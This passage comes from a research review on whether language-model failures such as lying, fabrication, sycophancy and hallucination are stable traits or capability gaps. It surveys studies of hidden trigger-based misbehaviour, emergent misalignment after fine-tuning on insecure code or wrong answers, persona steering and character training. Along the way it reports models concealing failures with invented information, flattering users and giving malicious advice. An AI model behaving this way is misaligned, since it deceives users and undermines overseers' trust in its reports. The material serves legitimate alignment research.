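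The model probably already fabricated in certain contexts, so a small change was enough to make it do so generally. The other two behaviours probably had to be developed from a weaker starting point. Experiments on models whose hidden behaviours were known support this. Kane and colleagues trained five small models to misbehave only under particular system prompts and compared them with five that never misbehaved. Ten kinds of adversarial prompt failed to distinguish the two groups. Training 5 percent of the parameters separated them, because each model with a hidden behaviour came to show it more strongly than its counterpart.

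How easily a model learns a behavior also depends on more than its ability. Gemma 3 27B, which tends to express distress in long conversations, learned to express it openly with 5 percent of the adapter. It needed at least 25 percent to learn to answer English questions in Greek or to mention birds in almost every sentence, although it presumably had the vocabulary for both.

The Qwen result could have other explanations, though. Developers train models not to abuse users or recommend drugs, so earlier training may have slowed the appearance of those behaviours. Invented program output also looks much like an ordinary helpful answer, which could make it easier to learn. In one comparison, a model with a hidden habit of leaving tasks unfinished struggled to learn that same habit from limited training, so slow learning does not prove that a disposition is absent. Kane and colleagues did not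 establish how often the method gives false positives or false negatives.

The experiment also does not show whether fabricated execution is deception. Qwen may represent that no code ran and claim otherwise. Or it may be hallucinating about its own actions, continuing a familiar pattern in which a program's output follows the program, without representing anything about whether the code ran. MASK-style neutral questions about whether the model can run code would help distinguish these cases.

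A case from OpenAI is easier to classify. In September 2026 the company disclosed six kinds of misaligned behaviour seen in training and evaluation over the previous six months. Slashdot's *OpenAI Admits Six More Instances of AI Models Acting Deceptively* (2026), quoting CNN, reports that some instances of its 5.6 Sol model in training included directives to invent information to conceal failures from the user. A directive to conceal a failure implies that the model has registered it, so ignorance can't explain the behaviour. In another case, an agent uploaded files to the internet so that it could cite them. The incidents involved unreleased or internal research models, and the report gives no rates, so the disclosure doesn't show how common such behaviour is in products.

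### A trait or a response to the situation?

On one view, a model that lies has a stable trait of dishonesty that it carries from task to task. On another, the model lies when a situation rewards lying or a role calls for it, and is honest elsewhere.

MASK alone can't show whether a model's lying is a trait, because it treats the model's neutral answers as its beliefs. It counts a lie only when an answer given under pressure contradicts those beliefs, so a model that also lied without pressure would appear mistaken. But the benchmark tests different models in the same situations, and their results differ a great deal. Ren and colleagues also asked models to choose between outcomes such as returning a lost wallet and falsifying a financial report. Models that valued the honest outcomes more lied less often. The correlation was about −0.52, and it was stronger when the researchers excluded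 cases without a consistent belief. We would expect this if honesty were a trait, although both measures could simply reflect how thoroughly a developer trained for honesty.

Evidence for the situational view comes from changing a model's behavior without changing its weights. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) reports that models are more likely to choose the honest option when they can reason before answering. On Scale Labs' leaderboard, reasoning raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 72 to 82 percent, but Gemini 2.0 Flash scored about 49 percent with or without it, so the effect of the situation also depends on the model.

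Smith and colleagues also ask whether a model that gives a false answer is trying to make the user believe it or is acting on a learned reflex. A dog that whines at the door may want its owner to believe that it needs to go out, or it may have learned that whining gets the door opened. One can tell which by watching what it does when the owner is plainly sceptical. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice probably does so by reflex, without aiming to affect what Alice believes. In one of their examples, a user asked Gemma 3 27B a question about modifying a virus, said that a right answer would help to build a weapon, and asked for only a letter. Gemma gave a wrong letter, then explained that it had done so deliberately to disrupt the user's goal. A model that was trying to fool the user would be unlikely to say so. Gemma seems to have been caught between refusing and following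 the format.

The two views are compatible if each model lies whenever the incentive to lie exceeds its own threshold. Suppose three situations have incentives of 2, 5 and 8. A model with a threshold of 3 lies in two of them, and a model with a threshold of 7 lies in one. Removing the incentive stops both from lying, and training that raises the threshold makes a model honest in more situations, including untested ones.

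This picture fits the steering results and the gaps between developers, but a single threshold is probably too simple. A single threshold implies that a model that lies more than another under one kind of pressure never lies less under a different kind. Giving way to users does not follow that pattern, since models' ranks when the user stated an opinion were almost unrelated to their ranks when the user objected without giving a reason. Probes trained on one kind of lie also work poorly on others, which suggests several dispositions, though it may only reflect how people train the probes. A more direct test is to train a model towards one kind of dishonesty and see whether it becomes dishonest in other ways, since some forms of narrow training do affect behaviour more widely.

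## Training on wrong answers that changes conduct elsewhere

Anthropic trained small models on wrong maths answers from a dataset called Mistake GSM8K II, and the models also became more sycophantic, more prone to making things up and sometimes malicious.

This is hard to explain if errors are only missing skill. Training on wrong sums should make a model worse at arithmetic, and perhaps at physics or bookkeeping, but not more sycophantic. Unless the training damaged the models generally, the wrong answers must have taught them something besides wrong arithmetic.

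### Insecure code

In the best-known case, Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The users had not asked for insecure code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) lists some of the model's later replies to questions unrelated to programming: it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and advocated eradicating humans. Betley and colleagues called the effect *emergent misalignment*.

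*Follow the Gradient* (2026) also describes two controls. Training on secure code did not change the model's conduct elsewhere, and neither did training on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching purposes. Learning to write insecure code is therefore not enough to cause that change.

In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) repeated the experiment on four models. They asked each model eight open-ended questions 30 times each, and GPT-4o scored the answers from 0 to 100, with higher scores meaning better alignment with human values.

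| Model | Before training | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

Training on secure code also lowered the scores of the two Qwen models, so part of their decline comes from further training of any kind. A general loss of ability doesn't explain the rest, because none of the four models did detectably worse on 228 MMLU questions after training on insecure code. GPT-4o and Qwen3 scored about 2.3 points lower, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

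### Wrong advice and the features behind it

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI showed in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that the effect isn't specific to code. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, car maintenance and maths, along with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. They then trained copies of GPT-4o on each set of answers and tested them with 44 prompts. When asked for ways to make money quickly, the copy trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money. Training on wrong answers in any of the eight fields led to malicious or illegal suggestions, while training on correct answers did not. Subtle errors had a slightly stronger effect than obvious ones.

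The effect also appeared when the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward the reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers. They suspect that training draws on something already in the model, because a reward is a single number and carries much less information than a written answer. Some of the retrained models' written reasoning referred to a "bad boy persona".

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to find out what had changed inside GPT-4o. They selected the 1,000 features whose activity rose most after training on wrong answers, steered the model with each, and kept the ten that controlled its misbehaviour most strongly. They named the strongest the "toxic persona" feature. In ordinary text, it is active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Several of the others respond to sarcasm.

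Adding the toxic-persona direction made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and subtracting it suppressed misbehaviour in the retrained models. Even without steering, the feature was more active in those models, which links it to their misbehaviour.

Malice and inaccuracy were separable. Steering with the toxic-persona feature made the model recommend illegal acts more often but did not increase its factual errors, while steering with one of the sarcasm features did cause factual errors. A model trained on wrong answers may therefore acquire several dispositions at once.

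A small amount of further training reversed the change. Wang and colleagues retrained the GPT-4o that had learned from insecure code, using 35 training steps of four secure-code examples each. Its misalignment score fell to 0.1 percent, which came from a single ambiguous answer. The same amount of correct health advice lowered the score to 0.5 percent. Correct health advice contains nothing about robbing banks, so the model must still have been able to behave as it did before. But the model retrained on health advice remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Correct advice from another field seems to suppress the wider misalignment without fully removing the tendency to write insecure code.

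Quick recovery can be misleading, however. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B alternately on harmful and sound financial advice. At first, 40 sound examples seemed to restore the model, which then resisted further harmful training. But the sound answers were much longer than the harmful ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and harmful training worked again. The study used one fairly small model, and OpenAI's result may have a different cause, but quick recovery alone does not prove that training changed only a disposition.

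### What kind of character would answer this way?

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give the most developed explanation in *The Persona Selection Model*. They propose that a model learns to imitate many characters in pretraining, and that post-training selects and refines one, the Assistant. Each further training example is then evidence about what the Assistant is like. If the Assistant inserts security flaws that nobody asked for, it is more likely to be malicious, and a malicious character would also give harmful advice on other subjects.

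Bayes' rule shows how quickly such evidence can add up. Suppose the model starts out almost certain that the Assistant is a careful programmer:

| | Careful | Careless | Saboteur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability at the start | 97% | 2% | 1% |
| Chance of writing a security flaw | 1% | 20% | 80% |
| Probability after one flaw | 45% | 18% | 37% |
| Probability after two flaws | 1% | 11% | 88% |

If the user asks for flawed code, all three characters will write it about equally often, so the probability of each character hardly changes. That would explain the control with teaching requests. Developers can apply the same idea by rewriting training prompts to ask for the bad behaviour, a technique called *inoculation prompting*. Real training adjusts a model's weights in small steps and may not follow Bayes' rule exactly.

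It is less obvious why wrong maths should suggest a bad character and not just a poor mathematician. One possible reason is that a poor mathematician gets some sums right. If a poor mathematician is wrong half the time and a deceiver is wrong 95 percent of the time, each wrong answer multiplies the odds in favour of the deceiver by 1.9, and ten in a row multiply them by about 600. OpenAI's experiments with mixed data fit this idea, since mild misalignment appeared when 25 percent of the health answers were wrong, but for code it appeared only at 75 percent. The results also fit a simpler explanation, that more bad data does more harm. The character explanation can account for either an incompetent character or a malicious one after the fact, which makes it weaker as a prediction.

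Marks and colleagues treat ordinary slips differently, such as stating that 9.11 is larger than 9.9 or miscounting the letters in "strawberry". They compare the model to an author. If a character in a novel says that water boils at 50°C, the author may have meant the character to be wrong, or may not know the right figure. They think most strange chatbot mistakes are of the second kind, which makes them capability gaps in the model rather than traits of the character it writes.

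*Story Imprinting* (2026) extends the account to training data that isn't directly about the Assistant. Models were trained only on third-person stories about human characters, and the Assistant still took on traits from characters it resembled.

### Other explanations

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) argues that narrow training erodes a model's earlier safety training. That can't be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues found about as much misalignment when they gave narrow training to a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. Before that training, this version misbehaved on 7 percent of the test, but only in a few narrow areas.

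Broad misbehaviour may also be easier to learn than narrow misbehaviour. *Follow the Gradient* describes an earlier argument that general misalignment fits the training data better and is more stable than a habit confined to one task. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the training schedule to look for a model that learned the narrow task equally well but behaved better elsewhere, and found no strong example. This is compatible with the character account, because adopting a familiar character could be the easiest way to fit the data.

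In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue that misalignment spreads through ordinary generalisation, and they reject explanations based on characters. Before training, they measured how far the activations for each of 822 test prompts lay from the average for the training prompts. After training, the models gave more malicious answers to the closer prompts. The rank correlation between distance and malice averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 before training. Training data written as code produced about half as much misalignment as data with the same content written as advice.

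Li and colleagues also found no single direction for misalignment. In one model, the directions produced by training on bad medical and bad financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, but the medical direction was almost perpendicular to the insecure-code direction. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medically trained model raised its misalignment rate from 4.5 to 15.3 percent, while removing the medical direction lowered the rate to 1.3 percent.

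They then told models without this training to act evil and found that, on average, malice no longer depended on distance from the training data. They conclude that emergent misalignment isn't a switch to an evil persona. But under the evil prompt, the correlation between malice and distance varied widely across the four models, from −0.66 to 0.69, and Olmo's was almost the same as after training. A character might also appear mainly in situations that resemble the training examples. The results are evidence against a complete change of character, but not against a partial one.

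Costa and Vicente suggest that training on harmful data also damages a model's ability to keep the characters it plays distinct. They asked each model to play 100 different people and rate 30 moral questions from 0 to 5. GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 19 percent of the time before this training, 48 percent after training on secure code and 73 percent after training on insecure code. Its answers when playing the same person also became less consistent, although secure code caused much of that change as well. If they are right, emergent misalignment includes the loss of a skill that MMLU doesn't measure, so part of it may be a capability gap.

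### Drift away from the Assistant

If post-training selects a character, a conversation might also move the model away from it without further training. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for such movement in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost, and answer 240 questions under five instructions per role. They then used the mean activation for each role to map the characters the model could play.

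The main direction of variation on this map was nearly the same in all three models, with consultants and reviewers towards one end and bards and ghosts towards the other. The models' default character lay almost at the consultants' end. The researchers defined the *Assistant Axis* as the mean activation of the default character minus the mean over all the roles. Adding this direction to models that had only been pretrained made them describe themselves more often as helpful professionals, such as therapists and consultants, so post-training seems to have built on characters that were already there.

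Steering a model away from the Assistant could make it invent a human biography. When researchers asked Qwen, playing an economist, where it came from, it correctly answered that Alibaba had developed it in China. With steering, it answered that it had been born in São Paulo. This is a clear example of a trait-like hallucination, because the model answered correctly until its character changed.

The researchers then had other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. Conversations about coding and writing kept the models near the Assistant. Conversations with emotionally troubled users, or about the model's own nature, moved them well away from it. The user's latest message largely predicted where the next reply would fall. A model further from the Assistant was more likely to comply with a harmful request, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. Conduct also depended on the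 role, since the demon did more harm than the angel although both lay about equally far from the Assistant.

To limit drift, the researchers set a minimum for how Assistant-like an activation could be:

h' = h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation, v is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, h·v measures how far h lies along that axis, and τ is the minimum. Take v = (1, 0) and τ = 3. An activation of (1, 4) lies 1 unit along the axis, so the rule moves it to (3, 4). An activation of (5, 4) is past the minimum, so it doesn't change. Unlike ordinary steering, the method doesn't alter activations while the model is behaving normally.

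In Qwen and Llama, this *activation capping* cut harmful answers to prompts that assign a malicious role by nearly 60 percent, with no overall loss on four tests of ability. The researchers chose the best of many settings partly by these measures, so the gain could be smaller elsewhere. The method also worked in individual conversations, including one where a simulated user came to believe they were awakening the model and mentioned that their family was worried. Qwen called the user "a pioneer of the new kind of mind" without capping, but hedged and encouraged healthier behaviour with it. The model's weights were the same both times, so a lack of knowledge can't explain the flattery. All the users were simulated, and none of the models was among the most capable of its time.

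### Which failures spread together

Domingues and colleagues provide the broadest test of spread. They trained eight open models on 13 datasets of bad answers and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour, leaving out questions from the same field as the training data. They expressed each change as a share of the room the model had to get worse:

shift = (new rate − old rate) / (1 − old rate)

A model whose deception rate rises from 60 percent to 80 percent has a shift of 0.5. The table gives average shifts for four behaviours and, for comparison, results for models trained on good answers to the same prompts.

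| Behaviour | After bad answers | After good answers |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | 0.43 | −0.11 |
| Hallucination | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Discrimination | 0.24 | −0.01 |
| Sycophancy | 0.13 | 0.00 |

Hallucination, sycophancy and deception tend to rise together. Training on invented facts or sycophantic answers also worsened behaviours that the data did not target, with average shifts of 0.31 and 0.33 respectively. Similarly, when OpenAI trained models to cheat on programming tasks, the models became more deceptive and hallucinated more, but they did not show the openly malicious conduct that training on wrong advice had produced.

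However, the failures don't rise in fixed proportions. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of models with identical scores on the eight questions from the original insecure-code study. In 68 percent of the pairs, the two models' shifts on at least one behaviour differed by more than 0.20. A single disposition towards bad conduct would not produce such different patterns of behaviour.

Models trained on a dataset of wrong maths from the same researchers as Mistake GSM8K II gave no misaligned answers to the eight questions, but their deception shift averaged 0.31. Anthropic and OpenAI both saw malicious answers after training on wrong maths, so whether such answers appear must depend on the data, the model or the details of training.

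Measurements of deception are also among the least reliable. The two judge models' agreement with a human's labels was only 0.44 and 0.36, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The test scores answers against a reference or a known fact, so a model that has only become less accurate could look more deceptive. The newest model in the study, Qwen3.8-27B, hardly changed, but it also didn't learn the behaviour in its training data, so its result is little evidence about whether learning that behaviour would have changed its conduct elsewhere.

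Loss of skill does not seem to cause the spread. Gemma-3-4B lost almost six points on ability tests and Gemma-3-12B gained about one, yet their average shifts were nearly identical, at 0.217 and 0.220. Across all the models and datasets, changes in ability correlated only weakly with changes in hallucination, sycophancy and deception. The conduct of Costa and Vicente's GPT-4.1 got much worse without a detectable loss of knowledge.

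These experiments don't show that ordinary skill errors spread. The bad answers were deliberate, and in OpenAI's experiments GPT-4o wrote both the right and the wrong versions, so it could evidently tell them apart. A model that miscounts letters because it can't do better has no such difference to learn from. To test this directly, researchers could train two models on the same wrong answers, one able to solve the problems and one not. If the character account is right, only the model that can recognise the answers as wrong should start to flatter and deceive.

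## Old failures retested on newer models

The last of the five tests for telling a trait from a gap is whether the failure fades as models become more capable. The broadest evidence comes from Queen and Zou, who retested 50 widely cited findings and found that 44 percent had expired by their rule.

They repeated each finding's original set-up on 20 models from eight developers and fitted a trend to the results by release date. Then they compared the trend's value on 30 September 2026 with the original result:

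relative effect = fitted effect in September 2026 / effect in the original paper

A value of 1 means the effect is as strong as it was originally, and 0 means it is gone. A finding expires when the value is 0.2 or less, so a failure can still occur after the finding about it has expired. In 2023, Walters and Wilder found that 55 percent of the citations in ChatGPT's short literature reviews were fake. If the effect is the share of citations that are fake, that finding would expire once the share fell to 11 percent.

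A finding can also expire while some models still fail badly. Suppose the models in the original study abandoned 50 percent of their right answers when challenged. Of five new models, four abandon none and the fifth abandons 40 percent. If we use a plain average instead of the fitted trend, the new figure is 8 percent and the relative effect is 0.16, so the finding has expired.

### What faded and what lasted

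| Verdict | Findings | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 (44%) | miscounting letters, arithmetic in other number bases, missing facts in the middle of long texts, inventing citations, dropping right answers when challenged |
| Weakened | 17 (34%) | trouble combining two facts, invented names of software packages, social biases, giving in to prompts designed to defeat safety training |
| Persists | 8 (16%) | mostly preferences and judgements |
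| Strengthened | 3 (6%) | praise that follows the user's preference, AI judges' preference for their own answers, uneven choice of "random" numbers |

Queen and Zou class most of the expired findings as capability failures, but there are exceptions in both directions. This table sorts some of the findings by whether the failure seems to come mainly from a missing skill or from a disposition:

| | Expired | Still present |
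|---|---|---|
| Mainly skill | miscounting letters, arithmetic in other bases | trouble combining two facts, the reversal curse |
| Mainly disposition | reasoning too long about easy sums, preferring abstracts written by AI | praise that follows the user's preference, AI judges' preference for their own answers |

The *reversal curse* is the difficulty models have recalling a fact in the opposite order from how they learned it. It has weakened but persists. Failures to recall stored facts seem to disappear slowly, as the Gemma 3 results also suggested.

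*AI Models No Longer Invent References but Flatter More and More* (Gubailovsky, 2026), an article in the Russian magazine TechInsider, reports that findings that no longer hold had lasted about 16 months on average. One of the fastest changes was in the habit of overthinking simple arithmetic, which models stopped doing within about six weeks of the paper that described it. A model that reasons for too long about an easy sum can already do the sum, so more skill is not the obvious remedy. The preference for abstracts written by AI reversed in the fitted trend, which closing a capability gap would not produce either.

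The totals by subject give no sign that sycophancy and deception last longer than other failures. Six of the eleven findings on sycophancy and deception expired (55 percent), compared with 16 of the 39 findings on all other subjects (41 percent). Those 39 include nine findings on reasoning, of which five expired (56 percent). The groups are small enough that these differences could be due to chance.

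When asked for a random number, models pick some numbers more often than others, and this bias has grown in newer models. It is hard to classify as a character trait or a capability gap. Post-training makes models more confident in whichever answer they already favour, so it may also make them pick their favourite numbers more often. If so, the bias is a side effect of training, and neither a capability gap nor much of a character trait.

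### Invented citations

When Queen and Zou gave Walters and Wilder's prompts to recent models, GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented citations, though some other models still invented them. In Queen and Zou's separate case study of citations, the leading models' rate of invented citations was at or near zero.

Invented citations were probably only partly a capability gap, even in 2023, although they have been counted among the capability failures. A model asked for the date of a particular paper needs to know that one fact, but a model writing a literature review chooses which papers to cite and can limit itself to those it remembers well. Since 45 percent of ChatGPT's citations were real, it could evidently recall some papers. It could have written a shorter list, or said that it couldn't recall any more.

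Newer models may therefore have improved by learning about more papers, by becoming less willing to guess, or both. The AA-Omniscience scores roughly separate these causes for wrong answers, but nobody has separated them for citations. One test would be to tell the old model to cite only works it is sure of. If the fake citations mostly disappear and the real ones remain, the old failure was largely trait-like.

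Newer models still invent software packages and facts in specialised fields, though less than older models did. Models have seen less text on these subjects, so gaps in their knowledge may explain part of the difference from fake citations. Developers may also have worked harder to fix fake citations, which had embarrassed them publicly.

Fake citations are becoming more common in published research. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 references in papers from 2025 were to works that don't exist. The number rose sharply after researchers began to use language models widely, and fakes were especially common in fields that adopted AI quickly.

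The total number of fake references can rise even as newer models invent a smaller share of the references they give. Suppose 10,000 papers each include ten references from a model that invents 20 percent of them. That makes 20,000 fakes. If 200,000 later papers each include ten references from a model that invents 2 percent, there are 40,000. The papers in Yin's count also date from before the newest models in the retest, and some of their authors will have used old or cheap models. A count of fakes in the literature therefore can't show whether newer models fail less often.

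### Giving in less but praising more

The two best-known forms of sycophancy have changed in opposite directions. The finding that models abandon a right answer when challenged no longer holds for newer models, while their tendency to praise what the user prefers has grown stronger. This fits the steering experiments, which changed agreement and praise separately.

Developers may also find it easier to train a model not to give way when challenged than to train it not to overpraise. When a question has a known answer, they can generate a challenge to the model's correct answer and reward the model for holding firm, whereas there is no answer key for how much praise a poem deserves. Researchers have also studied giving way far more than they have studied praise.

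Even the part of this result that no longer holds is narrower than it sounds. *Who Flips?* tested seven frontier models on questions from all 57 subjects of the MMLU exam. After a model answered correctly, the researchers gave it a coherent argument for a wrong option, without overt social pressure. The models switched answers between 17.5 and 97.3 percent of the time. Persistence had a similar effect in the SPINE conversations.

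These results don't contradict the retest, because a persuasive argument is a different test from a simple challenge. A model that can't find the flaw in an argument may lack a skill, whereas one that gives in to a bare "Are you sure?" had no argument to evaluate. Training may have stopped models from giving in to simple challenges while leaving them largely vulnerable to persuasive arguments. Someone who read only that the finding no longer holds might wrongly conclude that current models keep their correct answers in both cases.

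### A flat trend and a reversal

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, measured a subtler behaviour, choosing arguments to suit the user. They took 30 decisions from economics experiments, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. For each, they wrote opening messages from two users leaning in opposite directions. The chatbot in their main experiment was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument when it supported the user's leaning than when it opposed it.

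They sent the same 60 messages to 102 other models from 17 companies. On average, these were about as sycophantic as the chatbot in the experiment, and newer models showed no trend towards more sycophancy. The models often gave one user the arguments they left out for the other, so they did not need new facts to treat both users alike. This kind of failure looks like a trait if it doesn't change much as models gain knowledge. However, the lack of an upward trend doesn't rule out a slow decline, and an average over 17 companies can hide increases at some and decreases at others.

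Commercial incentives may partly explain the flat trend. Conlon and Schwardmann also had people use a version of the chatbot instructed to be more sycophantic, which made it 59 points more likely to raise a supporting argument than an opposing one. People found this version less useful and less enjoyable. If users like about as much validation as they now get, companies have little reason to add more and perhaps little reason to remove any.

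Sycophancy has risen and then fallen within a single family of models. In *The Granularity Gap*, Keough (2026) gave 350 prompts to eight models from three generations of Google's Gemini. Some prompts demanded praise for the user's intellect, some asked for approval of past misconduct, and others contained a false premise. An AI judge scored each reply from 1 (not sycophantic) to 5 (enthusiastically sycophantic). The table gives averages over three conditions, two of which included an instruction to challenge the user's errors.

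| Generation | Flash (smaller) | Pro (larger) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 | 1.43 | not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 | 1.71 | 1.94 |
| Gemini 3.0 | 1.53 | 1.46 |

Without added instructions, the generation-wide average rose from 1.90 for Gemini 2.0 to 2.64 for Gemini 2.5, and the best Gemini 3.0 model only got back to the level of 2.0 Flash. A capability gap that closed in one generation should not reopen in a more capable one, so this reversal is better evidence of a trait than a steady decline would be.

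A short instruction to put truth before agreement lowered the average sycophancy score across models from 2.21 to 1.16. On prompts that demanded praise, it lowered the score from 3.27 to 1.28. Since the lowest possible score is 1, the instruction removed nearly nine tenths of the measurable sycophancy in both cases. In seven of the eight models, it worked better than a longer instruction that prescribed reasoning steps. The short instruction, like the accuracy prompt in the FIGS tests, supplied no facts, so most of this sycophancy was trait-like. The FIGS prompt reduced warmth, which Keough did not score.

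The measurements have weaknesses. The judge, Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, was also the model with the best score. Simple favouritism is unlikely to explain the result, because the judge marked its own generation slightly more harshly than the others after Keough controlled for the kind of prompt and instruction. Keough and three family members were four of the five human raters, so the raters' agreement with the judge is a weak check.

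Scores also rise and fall between neighbouring generations in model families other than Gemini. *The Moving Target* ran five benchmarks related to trust on three successive generations of Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma models. The average size of the change from one generation to the next, whether up or down, was well above what chance would produce. If a score goes from 60 to 70 and back to 60, it changes by ten points each time but ends where it began. Comparing only two neighbouring generations would suggest a clear trend, up or down depending on which two the researchers picked.

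### Do stronger models flatter more?

Some researchers expect sycophancy to get worse as models improve. Keough cites work by Wei and colleagues for the view that larger models are more sycophantic because they are better at detecting what the user wants. When results get worse as models grow, it is called *inverse scaling*.

Flattery takes some skill, because a model has to detect which answer would please the user before it can give that answer. Suppose a small model detects the user's preference in 40 percent of conversations and goes along with it in half of those, so it is sycophantic in 20 percent of all conversations. A larger model detects the preference in 90 percent and goes along with it in 40 percent of those, so it is sycophantic in 36 percent. The larger model fails more often even though its disposition to flatter is weaker. A rising rate of sycophancy can therefore come from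 growing skill, although a falling rate can still come from a weakening disposition.

The Gemini results give the general claim little support. The larger 2.5 model was more sycophantic than the smaller one, and Keough suggests that it used its better reasoning to justify agreement. But in the next generation, the larger models did slightly better than the smaller one. If size itself caused the problem, the order should not have changed from one generation to the next. The difference in Gemini 2.5 may have come from how Google trained the Pro model, but we can't tell from the scores alone.

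Keough also found that replies with higher sycophancy scores tended to be less truthful, and that this correlation rose from 0.30 to 0.41 to 0.50 over the three generations. Keough takes this to mean that sycophancy now reduces accuracy more when it occurs. But a correlation measures how consistently two scores change together, not how much accuracy is lost. The same judge gave both scores, so its errors may also affect both.

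### Why fading does not identify a gap

Developers learn about their models' failures from research and complaints. Mark Finlayson, a computer scientist quoted in Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* (2026), describes AI companies as spending their time on "producing models that respond to observed problems". Queen and Zou chose famous findings, which favours the traits that developers have had most reason to train away. Their choice therefore probably makes traits look more short-lived than they are, and a trait that few people have noticed could last much longer.

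An update to OpenAI's GPT-4o in April 2025 shows how quickly training can change a trait. After the update, the chatbot praised almost any idea, including harmful ones, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. According to Gubailovsky, OpenAI admitted that it had relied too much on users' immediate approval or disapproval of answers. The software company Nanonets quotes OpenAI's further explanation that a new reward signal had weakened the main one, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

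So training had been suppressing sycophancy in the earlier, milder GPT-4o without removing it, and the tendency returned when the suppression weakened. Anyone who had tested only the model before the update might have concluded that the failure was fading as models improved. OpenAI's pre-release tests also missed the change.

The counts from the retest allow a rough estimate of how much fading reveals. Take the reasoning findings as typical gaps and those on sycophancy and deception as typical traits. By Bayes' rule, learning that a failure has expired multiplies the odds that it was a gap by:

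(5/9) / (6/11) ≈ 1.02

Someone who began at 50 percent would end at about 50.5 percent. The groups are very small and neither is pure, so the true factor could be well above or below 1. Still, these figures don't justify treating expiry as strong evidence on its own.

A failure's persistence in newer models is also ambiguous, because capability gaps can persist as well as traits. The reversal curse has outlasted many bad habits, and general progress won't teach a model a fact that appears nowhere in its training data.

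Retesting over time is more informative when combined with the other tests. A relapse, as in Gemini 2.5 or GPT-4o, is evidence against a capability gap, provided the model's general ability did not decline. Researchers can also vary the original test. A model that has only memorised the answer for "strawberry", the best-known letter-counting example, will fail on other words, and a model trained to withstand "Are you sure?" may still give in to a longer argument. If the old model is still available, researchers can check whether a different instruction alone removes the failure, as it nearly did for Gemini's flattery.

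## What character training repairs and what it leaves

*Character training* comes after pretraining and aims to instill stable traits, values and manner rather than particular facts or skills. AI companies use it to shape their chatbots' personalities but publish few details of how they do it. If traits and capability gaps differ, character training should reduce trait-like failures but do little about missing knowledge.

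### From a written character to a trained one

Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, published the first open version of the method. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B to take on 11 characters, including sarcastic, poetic, sycophantic and deliberately harmful ones. The character they called "flourishing" tells hard truths and puts the good of humanity first. The training has three stages:

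1. A researcher writes a *constitution*, a list of about ten first-person statements that describe the character. One statement for the humorous character begins "I am not afraid to gently tease".
2. Another model, GLM 4.5 Air, reads the constitution and answers a set of prompts in character. The model in training answers the same prompts without the constitution. DPO then trains it to prefer the first set of answers to its own.
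3. The model writes 10,000 texts about itself, such as a Wikipedia-style biography, and holds 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself. The researchers then train it on all of these.

For each pair of answers, DPO reduces this quantity:

loss = −log σ(β(m₁ − m₂)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here m₁ is the change in the log-probability of the in-character answer since training began, m₂ is the same change for the plain answer, and β is a constant, which Maiya and colleagues set to 0.1. At the start, m₁ and m₂ are both zero and the loss is 0.69. If m₁ rises to 2 and m₂ falls to −3, the loss falls to 0.47.

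The preferred and rejected answers come from different models, so at this stage the model may also pick up habits of GLM 4.5 Air that are not in the constitution. Blank and colleagues found that sycophancy can spread this way.

The third stage adds details that the constitution lacks. A Llama model trained to be nonchalant, for example, wrote that its name stood for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI".

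The wording of a constitution may matter too. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) recommends describing who the model is, as in "I am risk-averse", rather than giving rules for particular situations. In that work, a Gemma model improved only after more than about 2 million tokens of training.

### How well the characters held up

Maiya and colleagues tested whether the characters were more than role-play by telling the models, for example, to ignore any role-play and respond naturally. A separate classifier then predicted the character from each answer. Models that had received their character from a system prompt often went back to sounding like a generic assistant. Steering held up better in Llama and Gemma but poorly in Qwen. Character training gave the best results on average, and a judge model usually rated its answers as more coherent than steered ones.

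In another test, the original model wrote the first reply, the user said "Tell me more", and the character-trained model continued. The classifier's score, where 1 is perfect, was 0.95 for both Llama and Gemma and 0.86 for Qwen. Without the third stage of training, the scores were 0.79 for Llama, 0.84 for Gemma and 0.66 for Qwen.

These tests measure how a model sounds, and a model can sound candid without being right. The researchers also ran five standard tests on three of the characters. The table gives percentages for two of these tests, MMLU and TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model avoids popular falsehoods.

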